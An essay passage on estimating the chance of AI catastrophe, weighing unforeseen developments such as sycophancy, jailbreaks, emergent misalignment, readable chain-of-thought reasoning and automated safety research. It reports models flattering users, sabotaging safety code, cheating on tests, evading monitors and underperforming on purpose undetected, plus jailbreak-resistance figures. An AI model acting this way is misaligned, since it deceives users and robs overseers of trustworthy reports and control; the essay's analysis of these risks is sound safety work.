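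Someone who thinks the present course leads almost certainly to catastrophe believes that few of the switches are right, so a random change can do little further harm. This fits Soares's remark that most of his hope lies in some surprise he hasn't thought of. But fragility limits how much he can hope for. If the machine works only when all ten switches are right, one random flip can't fix a machine with five right, and resetting every switch at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working.

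### Setting the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all

In the earlier example, the person's listed possibilities contribute 12 percentage points to their estimate, and their catch-all holds 20% of the probability. If they set *q* at 99% because 99% of conceivable goals are bad, their total estimate becomes about 32%, more than double the 15% they would get by setting *q* equal to the listed average. This choice of *q* treats the catch-all as a random draw of goals for an all-powerful AI, but the catch-all also contains economic slumps, new training methods, political agreements and everything else they haven't thought of, and any AI in it will have goals that came from training.

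Raising *q* is better justified in two narrower cases. If the catch-all includes powerful AIs with goals that nobody predicted, developers won't have tested for those goals or corrected them, as with the coin that nobody thought to move. And if someone's listed average is low because they are counting on one finely tuned plan, unforeseen changes are more likely to damage the plan than to improve it. Someone who is counting on several independent safeguards has much less reason to raise *q*.

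## Harmful AI behaviors that early threat models missed

Arguments about goals and training can only suggest how dangerous the catch-all is. Some of what it once held is now known, because language models have misbehaved in ways that the best-known early threat models didn't mention. Three examples are sycophancy, jailbreaks, and misbehavior that spreads from training on one narrow task. For each, it matters who foresaw it and when, how large a problem it is now, which safety measure it weakened, and whether it should change an estimate of AI catastrophe.

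### What the early threat models expected

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concentrates on an AI that plans far better than people do and has a badly chosen goal. Bostrom argues that nearly any final goal would give an AI reasons to protect itself, stop people from changing its goal and gather resources. An AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved math problem, might turn the solar system, including the people who asked, into computers to work on it. He also describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because misbehavior would get it shut down, and attacks once nobody can stop it.

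*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, is closer to ordinary engineering and uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover up messes so that it no longer sees them. Its owner might be too busy to check its work. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or keep habits that were safe in an office but are dangerous on a factory floor. The paper mentions attackers and deliberate misuse only in a short list of related problems.

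Yudkowsky's examples, such as an AI that turns everything into molecular smiley faces, also involve a system that is very good at reaching a goal nobody wanted. He expected many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that were already dangerous, so that experience with weaker systems would give little warning.

Parts of this have come true. A coding agent that edits tests to raise its score behaves much like the robot that covers a mess. But none of these writers described a system that learns from human text, is trained further on people's ratings, and then talks with hundreds of millions of users. The omission is less serious because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing mainly about superhuman systems. Chatbots' misbehavior is evidence that the writers' lists were incomplete, but it doesn't make the dangers they did list any less likely.

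### Sycophancy

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, warned about sycophancy in September 2021, though people sometimes describe it as a problem that nobody saw coming. She compared AI developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by interviews and trial work. Some candidates are "saints" who want to help, some are "schemers" with plans of their own, and some are "sycophants" who do whatever pleases the child now, even if it ruins the company later. All three types do well in the interview, so the child can't tell them apart.

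The first measurements came over a year later. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues automatically generated tests of model behavior and found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. This was evidence against the expectation that the problem would disappear as models improved. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied whether five AI assistants matched users' views, gave way on matters of fact and copied users' mistakes.

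In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised users' ideas so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It had no specific test for sycophancy, although researchers had been publishing such tests for more than two years.

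Cotra foresaw sycophancy but didn't describe the form its harm has taken. She was worried about very capable systems running companies and laboratories for people who couldn't check their work. So far, sycophancy has mostly hurt individual users, some of them already in distress, by encouraging their false beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* mentions a study that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of psychologically harmed users. Since everyone in that study had been harmed, we can't use it to estimate how often sycophancy harms people in general.

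Sycophancy is still common. Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave people more considerations for their position than against it and, on average, agreed with them and flattered them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no statistically significant trend since 2024. Chatbots built for the study were more sycophantic than any of these models, but even they didn't polarize participants' choices. At the current rate of change, ordinary models would take about ten years to become that sycophantic.

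Developers report some improvement. Anthropic says that its Sonnet 5 model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, when a user pushes a claim the model can identify as wrong, Opus 5 agrees more often than Sonnet 5 or Mythos Preview, but less often than all the company's other recent models.

Sycophancy is hard to measure with a single number. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses one of the stricter measures. It includes only questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are reordered, then measures how often a user's wrong opinion changes the answer. Repeating the opinion over several rounds raised the rate in all three models tested. Other studies count praise or approval of the user's actions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues,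 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and points out that none of this research checks whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

Sycophancy weakens human feedback more than any other safety measure, because a model that flatters its raters will score well whether or not it has learned anything else. It also weakens plans to have AI systems check safety work. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a serious flaw 90% of the time when nobody gives an opinion, but only 60% of the time when the researcher says the plan looks sound. Three independent reviewers would all miss the flaw 0.1% of the time without the researcher's opinion and 6.4% of the time with it (0.4³). Reviewers with the same training would probably all miss it even more often.

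Whether sycophancy should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. Someone who accepted Cotra's argument in 2021 had already accounted for it. Suppose someone else put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and assumed that better models would stop flattering people. If they now think persistent sycophancy is 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, their estimate should rise to about 17.5%. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is some evidence in the other direction, because OpenAI noticed and reversed a mistake quickly. But OpenAI noticed because the flattery was so obvious, and if it had been a little subtler, the company might have seen only that people liked the model.

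### Jailbreaks

Yudkowsky used to worry that an AI might talk its human guard into letting it out. In a jailbreak, a person instead gets the AI to break its own rules.

The general weakness was known long before chatbots. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see could make a neural network misidentify an image. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples* and spent years trying to defend against them with little success. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defenses and broke six of them completely and a seventh partly. Anyone who knew this work had reason to expect that people would find ways around a chatbot's safety training too. It was harder to foresee that they would often do so in ordinary language, or that companies would rely on this training to keep dangerous knowledge from the public.

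The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that testers found a *universal jailbreak* (an attack that works across a range of malicious requests) for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

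The effort needed to jailbreak some models has risen sharply. The table combines figures from the institute, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Anthropic's system card, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes tests by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimates the cost of finding one with its automated tools.

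| System | Type of misuse | Effort | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leading model, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes of expert time | UK AI Security Institute |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours | The Star |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Chemical, biological and cyber | $58 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
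| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Chemical, biological and cyber | None found; over $14,000 estimated | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Cyber | No universal jailbreak in about 116 hours | Anthropic |

These results aren't strictly comparable, because testers had different tools and aims. The $14,000 figure is also an estimate for a fairly unskilled attacker, and FAR.AI says that for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even so, the best defenses have clearly improved.

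Protection is also uneven within a single model. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of testers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model's safeguards withstood requests about biological misuse for five hours and other harmful requests for ten minutes. The institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It thinks resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into defense. An attacker who needs only one model to comply can therefore look for the company that put in the least effort, and in FAR.AI's tests that attacker would pay $58.

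OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time against Astra and 99.5% of the time against Sol. This calculation overstates what an attacker would achieve, because real attempts aren't independent, and companies also run separate filters and can ban accounts that keep trying.

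Jailbreaks weaken the argument that safeguards make it safe to release a model with dangerous abilities. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company relies on filters, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but "not negligible". Companies have no such control over models that anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix a weakness after release.

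People disagree about what jailbreaks imply for AI catastrophe. Some think they prove that safety training is shallow. On this view, the model keeps all its earlier knowledge and abilities, and training adds a habit of refusing that works only in familiar situations. If so, the training that is supposed to stop a more powerful AI from seizing control might also fail in situations nobody tested. The older work on images supports this view, because those networks also did very well on normal inputs and failed on unusual ones.

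Others reply that a jailbroken model has no aim of its own and is doing what somebody asked, so the danger comes from the user. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 is consistent with this view. The model tried to get around a filter or a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored, and the company says it did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. OpenAI likewise treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate dangers that need separate safeguards. But no user asked for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so a model can do serious harm without a malicious user.

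These views are compatible, because safety training can be shallow even if today's models have no hidden aims for it to restrain. In that case, jailbreaks are a warning about future models that do have such aims. As direct causes of AI catastrophe, jailbreaks matter less than the alarm about them suggests, because most of the disasters they could enable would leave survivors who could rebuild and stay in charge. Jailbreaks should raise estimates of catastrophe mainly for people who were counting on refusal training to hold under pressure, which probably excludes those who have followed the field since 2013.

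Progress against jailbreaks can also coincide with setbacks elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

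### Misbehavior that spreads from narrow training

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model further training, on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, surprised most people in the field.

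In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, then tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

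Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning, where it is harder to attribute to the training text. Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of complete answers to copy, and some general nastiness could be hidden in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each one. Wang and colleagues concluded that training must be able to produce broad misalignment easily, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the reasoning models they trained this way wrote in their chain of thought about playing a "bad boy" character.

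To look for that representation, they used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into millions of separate features. They compared the activity before and after fine-tuning and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important was one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The easiest way for the model to learn to give bad advice seems to have been to act like the sort of character who gives it.

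The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. In another replication with GPT-4o, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training on insecure code raised misbehavior by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general test of alignment. But the effect was much less common in models from four other families given the same training, and the paper cites a separate experiment that found no effect in one Qwen model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varies considerably between questions. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers, so the effect may become easier to anticipate.

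These researchers chose bad training data on purpose, but Anthropic's November 2025 study came closer to what could happen by accident. The company gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from its own training program that were known to be open to cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also developed other bad behaviors that nobody had trained. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found milder effects in their own test of cheating on real coding tasks, with more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

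The evidence on fixing the problem is mixed. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In Anthropic's study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case worked better. It still cheated, but the cheating mostly no longer led to other misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the misbehavior in place but hidden until something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. In its experiments with GPT-4o, the misbehavior returned more often when prompts looked like programming work.

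So far this has appeared mostly in laboratory experiments. Anthropic had AI models summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and found some cheating but no clear evidence of unexpected, coherent goals. That is reassuring, though AI models did most of the reading and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was reviewing its own product.

Emergent misalignment weakens the common assumption that it's enough to test a model on the task it was trained for. A developer who trains a model to give advice about cars will naturally test its advice about cars, and has no obvious reason to ask how it would make money quickly. Emergent misalignment also means that cheating on tests can do more than spoil measurements, because training that rewards cheating can make a model less trustworthy in other situations.

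None of the early threat models described above predicted that training a model to write insecure code would also make it malicious, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have either. Yet in February 2025 he called the finding possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training on insecure code has this effect, writing secure code and being kind to people must be connected inside the model. That supports the optimists' hope that an AI can acquire human values together, although the model also lost them together after training on only a few thousand bad examples.

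These findings could therefore reasonably raise or lower an estimate of catastrophe. Anthropic's result is a reason to raise it, because it connects an ordinary training mistake to sabotage of safety research, which pessimists have long feared. The ease of the repair and the weak effect in other models are reasons to lower it. Any change should be small, because none of these experiments involved a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

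### What the three cases have in common

With sycophancy and jailbreaks, researchers for the most part foresaw the kind of problem but not the form it took. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern only if "kind" is defined very broadly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that systems may fail in conditions unlike their training, but that covers almost any failure, and nobody used it to predict that training a model on bad advice about cars would lead it to give tips on robbing banks. One could also argue that these behaviors do harm without being steps toward catastrophe.

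The second half has more serious exceptions. Sabotaging safety research is the sort of step toward taking over the world that the early threat models described, even if the model that attempted it was too weak to get far. Flattering a user isn't such a step, and neither are most jailbreaks. But with one clear exception among three cases, the generalization is too unreliable for setting *q*, the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all.

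Each of these cases also weakened a measure that developers were relying on, whether human ratings, trained refusals, or tests limited to the task at hand. This fits the pessimists' claim that safety plans depend on assumptions nobody has noticed. The support is limited, because the cases were chosen for being harmful and so can't show how often surprises are harmful.

Emergent misalignment is better evidence that lists of possibilities are incomplete, because almost none of the thousands of researchers studying language models expected it. This is a reason to give the catch-all more probability, but doing so raises the total only if *q* is above the average for the listed possibilities. In the earlier example, increasing the catch-all's share from 20% to 30% raises the total from 20% to 22.5% if *q* is 40%, but lowers it from 13% to 12% if *q* is 5%.

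## Helpful surprises, and what the whole record shows

A record of only misbehavior would make any technology look bad, and language models have also turned out better for safety than many people expected. Optimists point to the models' grasp of what people want, their readable reasoning, and the safety research that AI systems have begun to do.

### Models that understand what people want

Older warnings about AI often featured a machine that follows orders too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a building, and it throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as an example in a 2017 talk. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the goal he gave it left out other things he cared about.

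Language models rarely make this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it used to. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand what people value, and had thought it would be hard to make the AI care. But he claimed that MIRI had also expected trouble with a separate task, giving a machine a usable measure of how good an outcome is. An AI's understanding alone doesn't provide one, since the AI could lie or stay silent. Barnett quoted Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". By 2023, people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a reasonable answer, though Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about what people value.

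Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, since 1996, that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need them but was never held back by the lack of them. Soares likewise recalled people assuming that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what "value" meant, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

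A commenter on MIRI's side explained why caring should be harder to train than good reasoning. An AI that reasons badly about one subject will probably make mistakes in others, so training that rewards accurate predictions corrects its reasoning. But an AI that doesn't care about people can predict the economy just as well as one that does. Another commenter answered that developers can penalize bad behavior in training just as they penalize false predictions. This works only for behavior they can recognize as bad, so the two sides still disagree about whether training can distinguish a friendly model from one that only looks friendly.

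Others questioned how useful GPT-4's moral judgment is. A program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would also give a machine access to human values, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model's grasp of values could be part of the system that makes the decision. That is an advantage, but the system would still have to act on those values.

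Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Even by MIRI's account, then, the order of events was a helpful surprise. If AI had learned to understand people only when it was already dangerous, developers could not have used that understanding to make it safer. They can now give instructions in plain language and have models check one another's work. This makes it easier to specify what people want, but it is little evidence about whether a much more capable AI would pursue it.

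### Reasoning that people can read

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that nobody knew what was going on inside a network's "giant inscrutable matrices". Nobody can read those numbers directly yet, but many models now write out a chain of thought in ordinary language before they act. This gives developers a way to catch a bad plan early, including one they hadn't thought to test for.

OpenAI has used these texts to study misbehavior by its own coding agents, and according to Gizmodo, the company says that monitoring the texts has helped its researchers reduce that misbehavior. Agents can be frank in them. When Anthropic researchers had AI agents compete to improve a safety score, one agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result, and explained that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

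But a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if it reflects what the model is doing. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI later found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control the text can't easily hide anything from its readers.

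That reassurance has since weakened. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's safety documentation, quoted by The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected, though the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

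OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor flagged 90 of them. If Astra received 45 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still caught 90%, or 90 times if the monitor caught only half. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favor Astra, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is harder to judge if the flags relied on the model's written reasoning.

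Part of the concern is about Astra's use of a *looped transformer*, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Kokotajlo warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

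Models' reasoning in readable text helped for a while and may keep helping, but it was never a permanent feature of AI. Someone who lowered their estimate in 2025 because of it should raise that estimate again to the extent that they assumed it would continue. A safety plan that relies on a helpful surprise has one more assumption that can fail.

### AI systems that do safety research

Karnofsky hoped that safe AI systems would do much of the work of making later ones safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a limited version of this idea. They chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks, and gave each to a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small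 open model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

For each safety test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. Fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and if any fraction is zero, the geometric mean is zero too. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

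For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's result on an additional test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always appeared in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behavior. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten problems, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

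The comparison with people needs more caution. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents learned from repeated attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues say this was not "a direct comparison".

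They also point out that the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, which favors lucky scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. The unseen test is better evidence that the agents' methods work, though it doesn't measure how those methods compare with people's. The fairest reading is that AI can search through many fixes cheaply, at about $4 an hour for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

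Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was resubmitting the same method in case it scored better, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The study's main limit is that the agents need a test to improve on. This matters most for unconceived possibilities, because nobody has written a test for a problem that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict new kinds of failure, but haven't shown that this works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even AIs that aren't sabotaging alignment research could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AIs notice, because much of the research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers may then go ahead with a dangerous system because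 they have a convincing but wrong solution, whereas they would know they had a problem if the research had found none.

### An audit of one pessimist

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 points on why building AI at or above human level would by default kill everyone. In the spring of 2026, a reader who isn't an alignment researcher checked how the list had held up. The reader still agreed with most of it, but thought that Christiano's predictions had matched the four years of progress better than Yudkowsky's had.

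The auditor rejected Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to solve the problems people want solved would also be able to solve those they don't want solved. Yudkowsky had compared this to the impossibility of building a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The auditor replied that companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular fields, and that a model trained in one field improves much faster there than elsewhere. Developers might therefore make AI good at detecting cheating or reviewing other models' work before it is good at anything dangerous.

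A commenter objected that specialized training can push one skill only a little ahead of the others. Models that become good at programming, for example, also become good at law. Programming and AI research could also bring dangerous AI closer, and companies can train these skills easily because the results are easy to check. Models are worse at the conceptual side of safety research because it is hard to check. Another commenter answered that published results in automated safety research were stronger than those in automated research on making AI more capable, partly because the safety experiments need less computing power. The first side didn't consider those results typical of the work needed to align a superhuman AI. The later study by Chen and colleagues fits both positions, since its agents did well on problems with clear tests.

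The auditor also noted that current agents don't resist when a user changes their instructions halfway through a task, although Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to build a powerful AI that accepts correction. Commenters replied that present systems aren't coherent enough to have long-term plans that new instructions would disrupt, but may become coherent enough as they grow more capable. The audit came before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

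The auditor's larger complaint was that Yudkowsky's arguments rely mostly on expressions such as "sufficiently powerful", so today's models can hardly be evidence against them. The best reply was that danger doesn't have to grow in step with capability. It could stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise sharply, even if each was only a little more capable than the last. If so, the pessimists and the optimists both expected the early models to be fairly harmless, and the models' harmlessness favors neither side very much.

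Christiano's better record also has limits. He correctly expected that AI would learn from large numbers of short tasks and make its first major contributions to science by working closely with people. But a commenter said he had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the same commenter, Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to slow AI progress, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year.

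A more basic problem with using the audit as evidence about the direction of surprises is that the list contains only reasons to expect disaster, so any item that turns out wrong is good news. Harmful developments that Yudkowsky failed to foresee aren't on the list, so they can't appear as mistakes. An audit of a list of safety plans would have the opposite bias.

### What a count of surprises can prove

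Suppose someone avoids this problem by collecting ten surprises in a fair way, and seven turn out to be harmful. If pessimists expect 80% of surprises to be harmful and the symmetric view expects 50%, the evidence favors the pessimists by:

(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1.7

So seven out of ten is only 1.7 times as likely if the pessimists are right. Someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now be about 63% confident in the pessimists' view. The result also changes quickly with the count:

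| Harmful surprises out of ten | View favored | By |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Symmetric | 9.3 to 1 |
| 6 | Symmetric | 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | Pessimists' | 1.7 to 1 |
| 8 | Pessimists' | 6.9 to 1 |

Reclassifying one surprise from harmful to helpful changes the ratio by a factor of four, enough to reverse the conclusion when the count is seven to six. People often disagree about whether a surprise was harmful or helpful. Emergent misalignment produced malicious models, yet Yudkowsky thought it might be the best AI news of the year. Readable reasoning was a helpful surprise in 2025 but is less clearly one now.

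People also disagree about what counts as a surprise. MIRI says it always expected AI to understand human values, Cotra predicted sycophancy in 2021, and Karnofsky listed AI safety researchers among his hopes. Excluding every case that somebody foresaw leaves few to count, but including them all means partly counting things that careful forecasters had already factored into their estimates.

Reporting can distort the count even more. A model that blackmails someone in a test makes the news, but one that unexpectedly behaves well usually doesn't. Suppose people hear about 90% of harmful surprises but only 40% of helpful ones. If half of all surprises are harmful, as the symmetric view holds, about 69% of the reported ones will be harmful, or roughly seven in ten. On the pessimists' view, 90% of the reported surprises should be harmful, so the same count of seven in ten now favors the symmetric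 view by about 4.6 to 1. The bias can also go the other way, because AI companies, which supply much of the evidence, have a commercial reason to publicize good results.

The calculation also assumes that the surprises are independent, but the best-known ones are not. Sycophancy, jailbreaks in everyday language, emergent misalignment, a grasp of human values and readable reasoning all arise partly because developers trained AI on human writing and then on human judgments, an approach few early writers on AI risk expected. In a sense, these are five consequences of one surprise, some good and some bad, so they provide much less evidence than five separate discoveries would.

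Counting surprises also ignores their size. One harmful surprise can outweigh several helpful ones, so a reasonable person can end up more worried even if most of the news has been good. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by someone working in AI safety, answers no, but its author had become more pessimistic about the field's plan since 2024.

### How much carries over to catastrophe

Several important surprises in AI have helped, which is evidence against the claim that nearly all of them are harmful. But nobody has collected these surprises in a way that would show what proportion help, so we can't conclude that helpful and harmful ones are evenly balanced. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that safety measures often depend on assumptions that later fail, and the decline of readable reasoning is another example of this.

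Even a reliable count would change an estimate of catastrophe very little. Suppose the person from the earlier example, whose listed possibilities contribute 12 percentage points and whose catch-all holds 20% of the probability, gives equal weight to two views. A pessimist puts *q*, the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all, at 40%, and an optimist puts it at 5%. The person's own *q* is then 22.5%, and their total is 16.5%. If seven harmful surprises out of ten make them 63% confident in the pessimist, *q* rises to about 27% and the total to 17.4%, an increase of less than one point.

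That calculation assumes that surprises from today's models are a fair guide to surprises from models that could take over, which Yudkowsky disputes. For example, he expects only very capable systems to deliberately deceive their developers. He guesses that if deception appears about as early as the typical problem of superhuman AI, about half of the other problems will appear even later, when developers may already be unable to trust what they observe. Researchers can provoke some of these problems early in experiments, but only the ones they have thought of.

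If the record has only a one in four chance of carrying over, the increase in the example shrinks to about a quarter of a point. The same discount applies to good news. If a model follows its user's intentions today, when people can still retrain or withdraw it, that is limited evidence of what it would do if they couldn't.

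## Whether there is time and room to correct mistakes

A surprise that breaks a safety plan doesn't have to end in catastrophe, because people may notice the failure and try again. An attempt with a 30% chance of success succeeds 30% of the time if people can make it only once. If they can make up to ten independent attempts, they succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). With retries a harmful surprise is a lesson, and without them it is final. Real cases can lie anywhere between, depending on how many failures leave people able to continue:

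| Failures that are final | Chance of success within ten attempts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97% |
| One in ten | 80% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 30% |

Retries help less when the attempts share a flaw. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an approach can't work at all, and a 40% chance that it works three times in four. A single attempt has a 30% chance of success, but ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to only about 40%. People whose approach can't work have to change it, and for that they need to understand why it failed.

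How well people correct mistakes can therefore decide whether the catch-all raises or lowers an estimate. In the earlier example, the listed possibilities have an average catastrophe chance of 15%, and the catch-all holds 20% of the probability. Suppose two people agree that 40% of unlisted developments would end in catastrophe if nobody intervened. One expects people to intervene successfully 70% of the time, which makes *q* 12% and lowers the total to 14.4%. The other expects them to succeed 40% of the time, which makes *q* 24% and raises the total to 16.8%.

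### The first critical try

In his 2022 list of 43 points, Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the *first critical try*, the first time anyone runs a system able to cause catastrophe, when a failure could not be undone. He accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. But he argues that when they eventually run a system that could kill everyone, they will have to rely on those lessons without knowing which still hold.

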